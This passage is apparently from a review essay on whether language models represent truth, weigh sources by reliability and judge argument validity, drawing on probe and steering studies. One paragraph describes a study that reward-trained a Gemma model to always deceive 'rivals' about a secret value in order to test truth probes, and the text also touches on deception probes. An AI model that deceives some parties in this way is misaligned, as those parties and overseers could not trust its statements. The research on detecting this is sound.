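The breakdown is harder to interpret, because the models may have failed to work out the truth or may have represented it in a form that a linear probe misses. They had to assess each equation without writing anything down, and many people would fail to verify (37 + 15) / (12 − 8) = 13 at a glance. Poulis and colleagues did not analyse the models' own answers, so it is unclear which explanation is right. Either way, the evidence for a truth signal is weakest where judging a claim takes several steps, as following an argument usually does.

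### Familiar wording

Haller and colleagues used perplexity to measure how familiar a statement's wording is. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among at each point. They then made the wording stranger without changing the meaning, by adding typos or by rearranging the words to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*. They trained new probes for each version.

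On simple statements in Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC was at least 0.96 for the original wording and fell steadily as perplexity rose. The AUC declined in all four model families tested, most steeply in the largest model, Llama-3.1-70B. The decline was just as steep for questions the model had answered correctly in their original form. The training text is public for one family, OLMo, and counts of how often word sequences occur in that text led to the same conclusions.

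The typing errors show that the model distinguishes true from false less well when it has trouble recognising the claim. They don't show that the probe detects probability instead of truth, because they affected true and false statements alike and so didn't separate the two properties. A person who knows where Paris is would cope with a few typing errors, so the result is evidence against robust knowledge. But perplexity can't be the whole explanation, because translation into French and Spanish left perplexity unchanged and still damaged the signal badly.

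Negation is a better test of whether the probe detects probability, since Marks and Tegmark showed that when statements are negated, the true one is often less probable. Researchers can also measure how well wording alone predicts whether a statement is true. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes scoring a probe by how much of the gap between a floor and a ceiling it covers. The floor is what simple features of the input can predict, and the ceiling is the most that anyone could predict from the full input. If wording alone scores 0.7 and the ceiling is 1, a probe that scores 0.8 covers only a third of the gap.

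Vicidomini keeps the baseline low by reading the model's state at the full stop that ends every sentence. Before the first layer, the AUC at that position is exactly 0.5. Without the full stop, it averages 0.534 across six models, because the state then encodes which word came last.

### The answer a task calls for

A probe may also detect whether a statement agrees with the model's own answer. If the probe's signal follows what the model believes, including its mistakes, the model may still be judging truth, since judgments can be wrong. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) applied truth probes to answers the models had written themselves. The signal could diverge from the facts but helped predict whether a model would retract its answer, which suggests that it follows the model's beliefs.

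A probe that follows the answer the task requires is a bigger problem. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) gave models a secret value of 0 or 1, which they had to report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With an ally, the true value and the required answer always match, so a probe trained only on those conversations could be detecting either. Jayabahu trained a Gemma model with rewards until it always deceived rivals. At the final layer, the ally-trained probe had an AUC of 0.006 for the true value in conversations with rivals, while a probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000.

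The true value was therefore still readable, and the ally-trained probe had followed something much closer to the required answer. In two other models, which gave rivals the same answer regardless of the truth, ally-trained probes scored 0.815 and 0.969. Probes can thus learn different things from ambiguous examples in different models. The prompt also states the secret value, so the successful probes may have read a copy that the model stored without judging whether anything was true.

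In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes in Llama-3.3-70B on five kinds of truth (true by definition, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical). Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the others. The researchers then told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. True statements now went against the instruction, so the researchers labelled them as lies. The probes scored about 0.55 with these labels, where a probe that followed truth alone would score near 0 and one that followed the instruction alone would score near 1.

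A probe trained on all the material together did well on every part of it, which Ying and colleagues take as evidence of a general truth direction. But to do well with the dishonest speaker, the probe had to classify false statements as honest, so it can't have been detecting truth alone.

### Widely repeated falsehoods

The hardest alternative to rule out is that the signal tracks common opinion. Marks and Tegmark could not separate common opinion from truth because their statements were uncontroversial. Bao and colleagues likewise acknowledge that their probes probably capture the overlap between widely accepted beliefs and facts.

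TruthfulQA is the natural test for separating truth from frequency in text, because it asks about popular misconceptions, which *HalluLens* (2025) notes occur frequently in training data. When *TruthfulQA* (2021) introduced the questions, the best model answered 58 percent of them truthfully, compared with 94 percent for people, and larger models tended to do worse. We would expect these results if the models had learned the misconceptions along with everything else in their training data.

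The truth signal is weaker on common misconceptions, but it doesn't reverse. In Vicidomini's Qwen model, the AUC of the truth direction was about 0.80 on obscure facts and 0.66 on TruthfulQA. If the misconceptions are repeated more often than their corrections, a signal that only followed the more often repeated claim should score below 0.5. But nobody counted them in this experiment, and correct answers in TruthfulQA often sound like corrections, so a probe trained on them could learn to recognise that style. The probes of Haller and colleagues reached at least 0.75 on TruthfulQA in Llama-3.1-8B, but they too had been trained on its answers. A fairer test is to train on ordinary facts and then apply the result to misconceptions. When Armstrong and colleagues did this with their science direction, the direction helped only a little.

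*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) used a probe to distinguish falsehoods that people once believed from falsehoods that people of the time rejected. The probe's direction was nearly perpendicular to the truth probe's, so the model represents having once been widely believed separately from truth. But today's texts mostly describe those beliefs as outdated, so the model could have learned from common opinion that they are false. According to the paper, its truth probes may also track coherence or likelihood.

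Ying and colleagues' finding that probes transfer to fiction is also consistent with a signal for agreement. Probes trained on facts about the world classed statements like "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" as true, though they are true only in a story. People also call such statements true, so this isn't a mistake, but the signal then covers what is settled in the relevant texts as well as what is true of the world.

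A decisive experiment would separate truth from frequency. Researchers could take a model whose training text is public, such as OLMo, and count how often each claim and its denial appear in that text. They would then train a probe on ordinary facts and test it on falsehoods and their corrections, matched in wording, where the falsehood appears more often. If the probe still ranked the corrections higher, frequency could not explain the result.

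### Statements the model cannot know

A probe with two categories must label every statement true or false, even when the model has no information about it. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, tested sixteen models on statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." They let ordinary truth probes abstain when confidence was low, but the probes often classified these statements as true or false with high confidence.

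They then trained a probe that used the hidden states of all the words in a statement and had a third category, "neither". It classified statements much better and transferred better to new subjects. The directions for "true" and "false" were not exact opposites, so a low score for truth is not the same as a high score for falsehood.

A separate signal for "neither true nor false" is more informative than a score halfway between true and false. But it may only be detecting strange names. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes making such names by imitating the letter patterns of real ones, and acknowledges that nobody can guarantee they don't appear in the training text.

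*Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) compares the effects of invented names with those of familiar fictional ones, as in "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean." In one experiment, the researchers put a hundred statements of one kind before a question about a real fact. The statements with invented names generally disrupted the models' answers more, and often made the models stop accepting over half of the true statements they had accepted before. A list of imaginary cities gives no reason to doubt that Surat is in India, so a system that weighed reasons should not have changed its answer.

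A better test would use unknowable statements in familiar words, such as the claim that the Milky Way has an even number of stars. If the "neither" signal also appeared for these statements, it would be responding to a lack of evidence rather than to odd spelling.

### Which rivals remain

For short statements about well-known facts, whether a statement is affirmative or negative can't explain the signal in the middle layers of reasonably capable models, though it explains much of what probes find in early layers and in weaker models. The probability of the wording is also an unlikely explanation, given the results on negation and the transfer of probes from sums to statements about cities. A probe trained only on cooperative conversations may still be detecting agreement with the required answer rather than truth, and nearly all the results could reflect common opinion. On claims that take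 several steps of reasoning, probes find little signal.

These results suggest that models do more than register which words tend to occur together. But they don't distinguish a model that judges whether claims are true from one that predicts text by checking each claim against what most of its training text agrees on, as Ravfogel and colleagues' small network does. Both would handle negation and accept Frodo's journey to Mordor. They would differ when a text gave good reasons to reject a claim that most other texts repeat.

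## Whether models assess the reliability of sources

One good reason to doubt a widely repeated claim is that the people who repeat it are often wrong. *Under the Influence* (2026) traces the study of this kind of alertness to the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber and colleagues, who called it epistemic vigilance. The paper defines it as the capacity to monitor other people's reliability and motivations. Sperber's group distinguished vigilance over the source (who is speaking) from vigilance over the content (whether what they say is coherent). Checking the sender's address on an email from your bank is vigilance over the source, while noticing that the email gives two different balances for the same account is vigilance over the content.

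A source's reliability does not determine whether a particular text is sound. A reliable newspaper may print a table whose percentages add up to 130, and an unreliable author may write a correct proof. Recognizing that a source is doubtful is also of little use unless it affects how much the reader believes the text. *Beyond Skepticism* (2026) describes vigilance as connecting a listener's beliefs about a speaker's trustworthiness and incentives to how far the listener should change her mind.

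### What a source's word is worth

How far she should change her mind can be calculated in simple cases. Suppose a question has four options, and a source picks the right one with probability r and otherwise picks one of the three wrong ones at random. If A is right, the source names A with probability r. If B is right, it names A with probability (1 − r)/3. When the source names A, Bayes' rule therefore multiplies the odds of A over each other option by

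3r / (1 − r)

At an accuracy of 25 percent this is 0.75/0.75, or 1. The source does no better than guessing, so its answer should change nothing. At 95 percent it is 2.85/0.05, or 57. If the four options seemed equally likely before, A is now 57 times as likely as each of the others, which makes it 95 percent likely. Someone who had given A a 10 percent chance should now give it about 86 percent. Below 25 percent, the source's choice of A counts against A. At 5 percent it should divide the odds of A by about six, and at zero it rules A out.

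In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) compared two small models from the Qwen and Gemma families with this benchmark. They gave each model 200 exam questions and told it that an independent predictor with a stated accuracy had chosen a particular option. The models reasoned in writing before answering. The table expresses the average change as the factor by which the prediction multiplied the odds of that option.

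| Declared accuracy | Bayes' rule | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 7.4 | 5.6 |
| 5% | 0.16 | 12.5 | 4.5 |
| 25% | 1 | 14.8 | 4.9 |
| 50% | 3 | 18.0 | 5.0 |
| 75% | 9 | 27.1 | 5.4 |
| 95% | 57 | 54.0 | 6.8 |

Both models moved strongly towards the choice of a predictor that was only guessing, and even towards that of one that was never right. Qwen's response varied far too little with the predictor's accuracy, and it was almost exactly correct at 95 percent only by coincidence. A test that used only reliable sources would have made Qwen look well calibrated.

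The models moved away from an option when the prompt explicitly said that someone rejected it. If a professor thought the answer was *not* A, the odds of A fell by a factor of about 22 in Qwen and 4.5 in Gemma. Descriptions of the source also had some effect. "My dog thinks the answer is A" multiplied the odds of A by at least seven, about as much as "my friend thinks", while a professor's opinion had more influence. A suggestion from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" multiplied them by only about 1.5, but for a competent deceiver the factor should be below 1. The models failed to infer that a recommendation from a bad enough source is a reason against what it recommends.

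Guo and colleagues suggest that training could produce this habit. They taught a very small network that one source carried no information and another carried some, then rewarded it for choosing the suggested answer regardless of which source suggested it. The network started following the uninformative source too, although it still followed the informative one more. Rewarding language models for going along with users might have a similar effect, but the experiment doesn't show that it did. The language models tested also had only a few billion parameters, and larger ones may do better.

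### Sources that proved useful in training

A model might also learn from its training data which sources to trust, as Joshi and colleagues suppose in their truthful-persona account. Much of the later discussion draws on a two-stage experiment in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024).

In the first, they trained a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters on questions about famous people, replacing each name with a random alias. For example, the answer to "What did xyz do?" was "Queen". Separate training texts defined the aliases, as in "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". Each definition began with one of two tags, both random strings of letters. Definitions with one tag always named the person the answers described, while definitions with the other always named someone else, so the tags worked like the names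 of a reliable and an unreliable source.

In the second stage, the model learned definitions of new aliases, with no questions or answers, so nothing in this stage rewarded it for treating the two tags differently. It still answered later questions about the new aliases more accurately when their definitions had carried the reliable tag. The difference was small but consistent, and it must have come from the first stage because the tags had no meaning before then.

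The effect depended on how informative the tags were, and it disappeared when each tag was right half the time. When the tags were 95 percent reliable, the source's reputation outweighed the evidence about a particular definition. The model absorbed the occasional false definition from the reliable source more than the occasional true one from the unreliable source, even though the questions and answers showed which definitions were true.

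It is less clear whether the model had learned to trust any source. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues gave new definitions a third, unfamiliar tag and asked directly whom each alias stood for, the model did better on those definitions than on ones with the reliable tag. They can't explain this, but the model may mainly have learned to disregard the unreliable source.

They also trained a probe on the model's hidden states for questions about an alias, to identify which tag had introduced that alias. The probe succeeded when the tag came after the alias but failed with the usual word order, so in the usual case the model probably wasn't recalling the source of a definition and then discounting the definition. The difference seems to arise earlier, during training. After the first stage, definitions with the reliable tag produced parameter changes more similar to those produced by the matching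 questions and answers, so learning these definitions helped more with the answers. Similarly, a person might take an article seriously when she reads it and later remember what it said but not where it appeared.

*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) interprets the result as evidence that the model infers the hypothesis about a source that best explains its training data. But the data in the experiment were artificial, and a test with more realistic text found little sign of the effect. *Believe It or Not* (2025) describes models trained on thousands of documents that all asserted the same false fact. The models adopted the falsehood just as firmly whether the documents cited well-known people and institutions, invented ones or none. They adopted it somewhat less firmly when the documents used plain language instead of technical language. This suggests that famous names in a document have little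 effect on what a model learns from it, and that an expert style may have slightly more. No source in these documents had a record of being right or wrong about other things, so the findings don't refute Krasheninnikov and colleagues.

### Familiar names

Models might still use what they know about real sources when they answer a question. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek et al., 2026) asked 13 models for numbers, such as the percentage of Americans who thought of God as a judge in 1973, then told each model that a particular news site had given a different figure and measured how far the model's answer moved. The 132 sites varied in popularity and in their reliability scores, which combined professional ratings.

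Over nearly 670,000 trials, a site's reliability barely affected how much a model changed its answer. When two sites made the same claim, the more reliable one changed the answer more in 51 or 52 percent of comparisons, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. The size of the change correlated at 0.07 with the site's popularity and 0.03 with its reliability. GPT-5, the newest OpenAI model tested, was better than its predecessors at resisting figures that would take it further from the truth, but no better at distinguishing between sites.

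The models did have some information about the sites' reliability. When asked to rate the sites, they gave scores that correlated at 0.41 with the professional ratings. When they rated a site immediately before reconsidering their answer, the size of the change correlated at 0.46 with their own rating but only 0.09 with the professional one. Their ratings were therefore partly wrong, and without prompting they hardly used the information they had.

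In *Brand-as-Memory*, Liao and Cao (2026) found where such knowledge takes effect in models that process images as well as text. They made screenshots of ordinary news articles, changed only the outlet's name at the top of the page, and asked, "Is this a credible, trustworthy news source?" In a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, the odds of "yes" over "no" ranged from about 550 to 1 for *The New York Times* to about 1 to 100 for the *National Enquirer*. The model's ranking of eight outlets was close to that of a professional rating service (rank correlation 0.88), although the model overrated the *Daily Mail*. Showing the logo without the name produced a similar ranking.

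A probe separated the reputable outlets from the others perfectly at every layer, even the first. This was suspicious, and a control task with random labels confirmed that such a probe could succeed just by recognising the outlets' names. Liao and Cao therefore trained a second probe to predict how strongly the model would answer "yes" for outlets left out of the probe's training. This second probe worked best at layer 19 of 28.

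To test for causation, the researchers replaced the final hidden state for an article under the *National Enquirer*'s name with the one from a screenshot of the same article under the *Daily Mail*'s name. In about the first 60 percent of the layers, this changed almost nothing. At layer 19 it moved the model's answer 37 percent of the way to its answer for the *Daily Mail*, and in the last layers nearly all the way. The late effect is unsurprising because the hidden state by then contains the finished answer. The depth at which the effect begins is more informative, and it was the same relative depth in a model from another family. Steering the state towards low credibility at layer 20 also lowered the answer for *The New York Times*. The same direction affected seven outlets that had not been used to find it, at 61 percent of the original strength.

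Liao and Cao wrote two versions of each article with the same facts. One cited named people and public records, while the other relied on anonymous sources and sensational language. The outlet's name had about 1.8 times as much influence on the credibility answer as the quality of the sourcing. On balance, the answer was still "credible" for the badly sourced version under a reputable name, but not for the well-sourced version under a disreputable name. The name had more influence than the sourcing in five of the seven models they tested.

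They conclude that the models give the source more weight than the evidence. But they asked whether this was a trustworthy *news source*, which a sensible person would judge mostly by the outlet's name, since one good article doesn't make the *National Enquirer* reliable. When the question was whether the article cited specific sources, the model's answer depended almost entirely on the content. An instruction to judge by the evidence and ignore the outlet reduced the name's dominance by 89 percent, compared with 41 percent for steering. The model could evidently assess both the outlet and the article, and the wording of the question partly determined which assessment it reported.

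A real outlet's reputation may reflect its actual record. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, removed that possibility by inventing both the sources and the facts. When two sources disagreed, 11 of 13 models favoured government agencies and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. All 13 tended to favour newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. Repeating a less credible source's claim could reverse these preferences. Under the benchmark, a second source with 75 percent accuracy should multiply the odds by nine again if it is independent of the first, but repetition alone should leave them unchanged.

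Other studies find that models prefer some sources over others but have little ability to tell when these preferences are justified. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) reports that the preferences sometimes completely override the content and often persist despite instructions to ignore them. *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (2026) tested 27 models. Most relied on documents more than on users and could not distinguish helpful outside information from harmful information. Further training on varied combinations of sources made models considerably better at this distinction.

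### Impossible statistics in a group conversation

Vigilance over content is harder to study, because a claim may seem doubtful only for conflicting with the model's existing knowledge. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, avoided this problem by using statistics that were impossible whatever the facts were. They showed six models workplace message threads in which a senior figure, an outside institution, an analyst and a third-party reference gave conflicting estimates. The threads concerned customer retention at a start-up, the return on an advertising campaign, or the prevalence of a disease.

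The versions differed only in how the analyst's message presented its estimate. One made a bare claim. Three described a plausible method, one without statistics, one with valid statistics and one with impossible statistics. Two described a method from an unrelated field, one with statistics and one without. In the retention case, the impossible statistics were a 95 percent confidence interval only 0.06 percentage points wide from 2,400 customers, when an interval that narrow would require millions of customers.

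They measured the analyst's influence with a source preference index:

index = (model's estimate − average of the other sources) / (analyst's estimate − average of the other sources)

The index is 0 if the model's estimate matches the others' average and 1 if it matches the analyst's figure. In one thread, the others averaged about 82 percent and the analyst said 49. Claude Sonnet 4.5's written reasoning called the analyst's interval suspicious, but the model then gave an estimate between 52 and 55. An estimate of 54 gives an index of (54 − 82)/(49 − 82), or about 0.85.

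When the analyst disagreed with everyone else, a plausible method greatly increased the analyst's influence, and valid statistics increased it further. Impossible statistics produced about 74 percent of the further increase that valid ones did. A careful reader would give impossible statistics no credit and might well trust the analyst less. In their written reasoning, the models questioned the impossible interval in only 12 to 29 percent of the retention cases, and they often endorsed the analyst anyway. When asked only which source was most credible, the models chose the analyst with impossible statistics 76 to 100 percent of the time, so they were not merely drawn towards a precise number.

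The same models could often find the error when they reviewed the analyst's message alone. All six identified the impossible interval at least 95 percent of the time. Pradhan and Goley conclude that models can find such errors but don't use this ability when they combine several sources. This holds for the retention case and mostly for the disease case, where five of the six models usually found the flaw. In the advertising case, which required knowing how small a certain probability could be, no model found the flaw more than 23 percent of the time, so the models showed little ability to find it even in review. The models also criticised every valid message they reviewed, which suggests that the request for a review prompted them to look for faults.

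Probes gave similar results. Pradhan and Goley trained difference-in-means probes on one subject and tested them on another, using Qwen and OLMo models with about 32 billion parameters. Probes for suitable versus unsuitable methods transferred well, with AUCs of 0.83 and 0.92. Probes for valid versus impossible numbers had AUCs of 0.52 and 0.56, close to chance, when the message appeared among several sources. When the message appeared alone, the states for valid and impossible numbers were much easier to separate, with average scores of 0.87 and 0.88.

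The figures for isolated messages should be read with caution because they count a reversed probe as a success. A probe trained on the disease case ranked every example in the other two cases backwards, so these models had no single signal for wrong numbers, even in isolation. The comparison between the two kinds of probe is also uneven, because an unsuitable method changed the whole description, while an impossible statistic changed as few as two characters. The probes read the hidden state only at the end of the prompt and the end of the model's written reasoning. A trace of those characters might survive elsewhere or in a form that the probes missed.

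Causal tests were consistent with the probe results. In Qwen, Pradhan and Goley disrupted the words that presented the analyst's estimate, then restored the original hidden states layer by layer to measure how much of the original prediction returned. The results were nearly the same for valid and impossible statistics. The presentation had a large effect when no other source supported the analyst's claim, which is when checking it matters most, and hardly any effect when most other sources agreed.

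They also tried giving the models three different instructions. A general request to evaluate the sources critically had almost no effect, and a request to verify the statistics lowered the influence of both valid and impossible ones. The third instruction was a checklist of the exact errors to look for. The table gives the index with no instruction and with the checklist.

| Model | Impossible, before | Impossible, with checklist | Valid, before | Valid, with checklist |
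|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.19 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.54 |

The checklist widened the gap in trust between valid and impossible statistics in all six models, from 0.10 to 0.28 in GPT-5.4 and from 0.01 to 0.22 in Opus. It therefore helped the models tell good statistics from bad, though only by naming the errors in advance. Qwen and OLMo still ended up trusting the impossible statistics more than before. Pradhan and Goley instead describe the result as blanket scepticism, because the models that trusted impossible statistics less also trusted valid ones less.

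Their overall explanation is that models respond to the style of competent analysis. Published analyses that describe a suitable method are usually better than those that don't, so a model can learn the association from text. Published statistics are nearly always consistent with one another, so a model gets little practice in catching inconsistent ones. This explanation fits the results, but the models may detect more than style. The models gave almost no weight to technical language from the wrong field, and recognizing that a method doesn't suit a question requires assessing the content. The experiments don't show whether the models recognized the mismatch or only found the combination of words unusual.

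### Whether a speaker means it

In Habermas's scheme, a speaker claims to be sincere as well as accurate, and she can be one without being the other. A friend who misremembers the time of a train is sincere but wrong. A swindler who invents a story about a cancelled flight may be telling the truth by accident, if the flight really has been cancelled.

No study seems to have trained a probe to detect whether a speaker in a text is sincere, separately from whether her statement is true. Deception probes concern the model's own output. For example, *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) trained probes on statements a model made when instructed to pretend to be an honest or a deceptive person.

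Models' answers suggest that they confuse a writer's honesty with the factual accuracy of the text. In *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025), a model asked to identify deceptive texts relied mainly on whether they were factually correct. It also took a writer's expression of belief as a sign of sincerity, even though a competent liar would express belief too.

The closest work on hidden states concerns motives. In *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, Wu and Shi (2026) gave a Gemma model a story about a doctor who reports a colleague's fraud, and trained probes for four possible motives, namely duty, concern for others, self-interest and a wish to harm the colleague. The probe for the wish to harm gave a low reading for the original story and a high one when the story stated that motive. The model's ratings of self-interest and the wish to harm matched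 the probes, but its ratings of duty and concern for others were well above them. Steering along the direction for a hostile motive raised the model's ratings of both self-interest and the wish to harm to the level that people gave.

A model can therefore represent why somebody acted, and its stated view can differ from that representation. But a speaker's motive is separate from their sincerity, since the doctor might report the fraud out of spite and still believe the report. To isolate sincerity, researchers could write stories that make a speaker's beliefs clear and include all four combinations: honest truths, honest mistakes, false lies, and lies that happen to be true. A probe trained only on honest truths and false lies could be detecting either truth or sincerity. If it also classified honest mistakes as sincere and accidentally true lies as insincere, it would be detecting sincerity.

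### Judging a source or recognising one

Most of these results could be explained by models only recognising the marks of a credible source, such as a famous name, an official title or the vocabulary of a competent analyst. The best evidence that models can do more comes from *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (Guan, 2026). Six models processed a log of river forecasts by two villagers, Oren and Teo. One had been right in 18 of 20 weeks and the other in 10, and Guan varied who had the better record. Neither the names nor the style of the forecasts indicated whom to believe.

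All six models gave a new forecast more credence when the better forecaster endorsed it, with increases of 15.5 to 41.1 points out of 100. If both outcomes were otherwise equally likely, a record of 18 out of 20 would justify about 90 percent confidence and a record of 10 out of 20 would justify 50, a difference of 40 points. Qwen3.5-27B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came close to this, at 41.1 and 37.8. These models are much larger than the ones Guo and colleagues tested, and their prompts contained the forecasts themselves instead of a single percentage. Either or both of these differences could explain the better result.

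The models also gave a good record more weight on some subjects than on others. Five of them gave the better forecaster considerably more credence about hidden natural causes, such as whether conditions in the goat pens had caused a fever, but hardly any more about spirits. When that forecaster claimed to get the predictions from a river spirit instead of a marked post in the water, every model gave less weight to the forecaster's opinion about natural causes, even though the record was the same. In two models, an appeal to intuition had about the same effect, so those models may have been responding, reasonably, to the lack of a method that anyone could check.

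Familiar roles still affected the models' judgments in the same study. Guan attributed deliberately meaningless statements to either a scientist or a spiritual leader. People had found the New Age statements more credible from the scientist, while the models mostly favoured the spiritual leader. When equally meaningless statements used physics vocabulary, most of the models favoured the scientist instead. The models seem to have given a speaker more credibility when the language matched the speaker's role.

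Models can judge a source by its record when the text includes that record and the task draws attention to it. Otherwise they mostly go by whether the source looks credible, and they do even that inconsistently. People also trust a well-known newspaper or a confident expert on appearances, but we can expect them to revise that trust when they learn that the newspaper has been inventing stories.

Guan measured only the models' answers, so it is unknown whether a track record changes the same internal signal as a famous name. Researchers could test this by inventing a newspaper, giving a model a list of the newspaper's past reports and whether each proved true, and measuring the credibility signal that Liao and Cao located. The signal would reflect an assessment of the newspaper if it rose after a good record and fell after a bad one, but only learned reputations if it responded just to names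 and logos from the model's training.

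## Whether models assess the validity of arguments

A model can check a single claim against what it has memorised. It can't check an argument this way, because whether a conclusion follows depends on how the statements relate to one another, and the same statement can appear in good arguments and bad ones. Arguments are therefore the most relevant evidence on Habermas's thesis, which is about reasons and not isolated claims. A true conclusion can have bad support, and a valid argument can end in a falsehood:

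| | True conclusion | False conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | All whales are mammals; all mammals are animals; so all whales are animals. | All whales are fish; all fish have gills; so all whales have gills. |
| Invalid | All whales are animals; all mammals are animals; so all whales are mammals. | All whales are animals; all birds are animals; so all whales are birds. |

The two invalid arguments have the same form, and all their premises are true. A model that classified arguments only by whether the conclusion was true would label the one about mammals valid and the one about birds invalid. It would also label the valid argument about gills invalid.

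### How belief interferes

These arguments are syllogisms, in which two premises and a conclusion connect three terms with "all", "some", "no" or "some … not". In 1983, Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard showed that people often call an invalid syllogism valid when its conclusion is believable. Psychologists call this kind of influence a content effect. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) reported the same effect in language models. In both people and models, it was minor on simple inferences but substantial on syllogisms and the Wason selection task, a harder puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule.

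Bertolazzi and colleagues measured the effect with 1,280 syllogisms covering all 64 possible types of premise pair, of which only 27 allow a valid conclusion. They filled in each type with ten sets of nested terms, such as labradors, dogs and canines, and made half of the conclusions plausible. Ten models from the Qwen and Gemma families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, had to classify each argument as valid or invalid, either immediately or after reasoning in writing. The content effect averages two differences in accuracy:

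content effect = ½ × [(valid, plausible − valid, implausible) + (invalid, implausible − invalid, plausible)]

It is 0 if plausibility makes no difference and 1 if plausibility alone determines the answers. The table gives accuracy in percent for two of the models.

| Arguments | Qwen2.5-32B, immediate | Qwen2.5-32B, written reasoning | Qwen3-14B, immediate | Qwen3-14B, written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
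| Valid, plausible | 100.0 | 98.7 | 97.3 | 95.3 |
| Valid, implausible | 60.9 | 93.1 | 60.9 | 92.5 |
| Invalid, plausible | 67.5 | 86.6 | 90.8 | 99.1 |
| Invalid, implausible | 98.0 | 100.0 | 97.1 | 99.9 |
| All | 81.6 | 94.6 | 86.5 | 96.7 |
| Content effect | 0.348 | 0.096 | 0.213 | 0.014 |

When Qwen2.5-32B answers immediately, the two differences are 39.1 and 30.5 points, an average of 34.8. Written reasoning removed most of the bias. Across all ten models, the content effect ranged from 0.063 to 0.418 for immediate answers and from −0.006 to 0.147 with written reasoning. An appendix gives slightly different figures for Qwen3-14B with written reasoning, including a content effect of 0.017.

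### Validity and plausibility inside the model

To look for the cause, Bertolazzi and colleagues computed a difference-in-means direction for validity from the hidden states just before each answer, using the model's own answers as labels. They computed a plausibility direction the same way, from a task in which the model judged single statements true or false. Steering along either direction had almost no effect in early layers but flipped nearly every answer in late layers.

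The two directions were similar, with a cosine similarity between 0.48 and 0.64 for these two models (1 means identical directions and 0 means directions at right angles). As controls, the researchers compared the validity direction with directions for whether a request is harmless and whether one term is broader than another. Those similarities were only between −0.17 and 0.13, although the task about broader terms used the same vocabulary as the syllogisms.

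Pushing a hidden state along the plausibility direction could also make a model call an invalid argument valid, and pushing it along the validity direction could make the model call a false statement true. In nine of the ten models, this flipped more than three-quarters of the answers at one or more layers. Models whose two directions were more similar also tended to be more biased. Across 57 combinations of model and prompt, an increase of 0.1 in similarity went with an increase of about 0.056 in the content effect, after controlling for written reasoning.

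Part of that last relationship may come from the labels. The accuracies in the table imply that about two-thirds of the arguments Qwen2.5-32B immediately labeled valid had plausible conclusions, compared with a little over a third of those it labeled invalid. The validity direction is the difference between the two groups' averages, so it partly reflects plausibility, and more so in a more biased model. This can't explain all of the alignment, because the directions were about as similar after written reasoning, when the answers were nearly unbiased. That result also means a model can have closely aligned directions and still judge validity well.

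The shared direction might also represent approval in general. "Valid" and "true" both say that something is correct, and neither control task asked about correctness. Steering worked only in late layers, where the model is preparing its reply, and Jang and colleagues found that hidden states contain information about both the judgement and how to reply. Researchers could check this by having the model answer with letters whose meanings change between questions.

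Bertolazzi and colleagues then tried to remove the bias. They averaged the hidden states over all the validity questions, subtracted the average over all the plausibility questions, and added 1.5 times the result while the model judged validity. In Qwen2.5-32B the content effect fell from 0.348 to 0.072, but accuracy rose only from 81.6 to 82.2 percent. The model made almost as many mistakes as before, but they depended much less on plausibility. In Qwen3-14B the content effect fell from 0.213 to 0.043 and accuracy rose from 86.5 to 96.7 percent. (The paper prints the same accuracy for this model with written reasoning, so one of the figures may be a copying error.)

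This vector is the same for every argument, so it contains no information about which ones are valid. If accuracy really rose by ten points, Qwen3-14B must already have been distinguishing valid from invalid arguments better than its answers showed. But the researchers chose the layer by comparing results, which makes the method look somewhat better than it is.

They suggest that the entanglement comes from the training text, where most valid arguments also have true premises. The text would then contain few valid arguments for absurd conclusions, so learning to predict it would rarely require a model to represent the two properties separately.

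### Other signs of logical form

In *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained probes on about 16,000 syllogisms. The probes predicted both validity and plausibility most accurately about three-quarters of the way through the layers. The researchers then steered models along the difference between hidden states that had led to correct answers and those that had led to wrong ones. In a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, steering raised accuracy from 58.2 to 73.6 percent.

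Fixed steering did not help a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, where pushing one way improved accuracy on valid arguments and pushing the other way improved it on invalid ones. The researchers therefore chose the direction separately for each argument. They found the labelled examples with the most similar hidden states, and steered according to whether most of those examples were valid. Accuracy rose from 77.8 to 92.6 percent, so the hidden states contained information about validity that the model's answers had not reflected. But the examples and the test arguments used the same logical schemes, so the method could have succeeded by matching familiar schemes. On ProntoQA, a test of longer deductions, fixed steering with directions from the syllogisms improved two models by 3 to 4 points and made a third 10 points worse.

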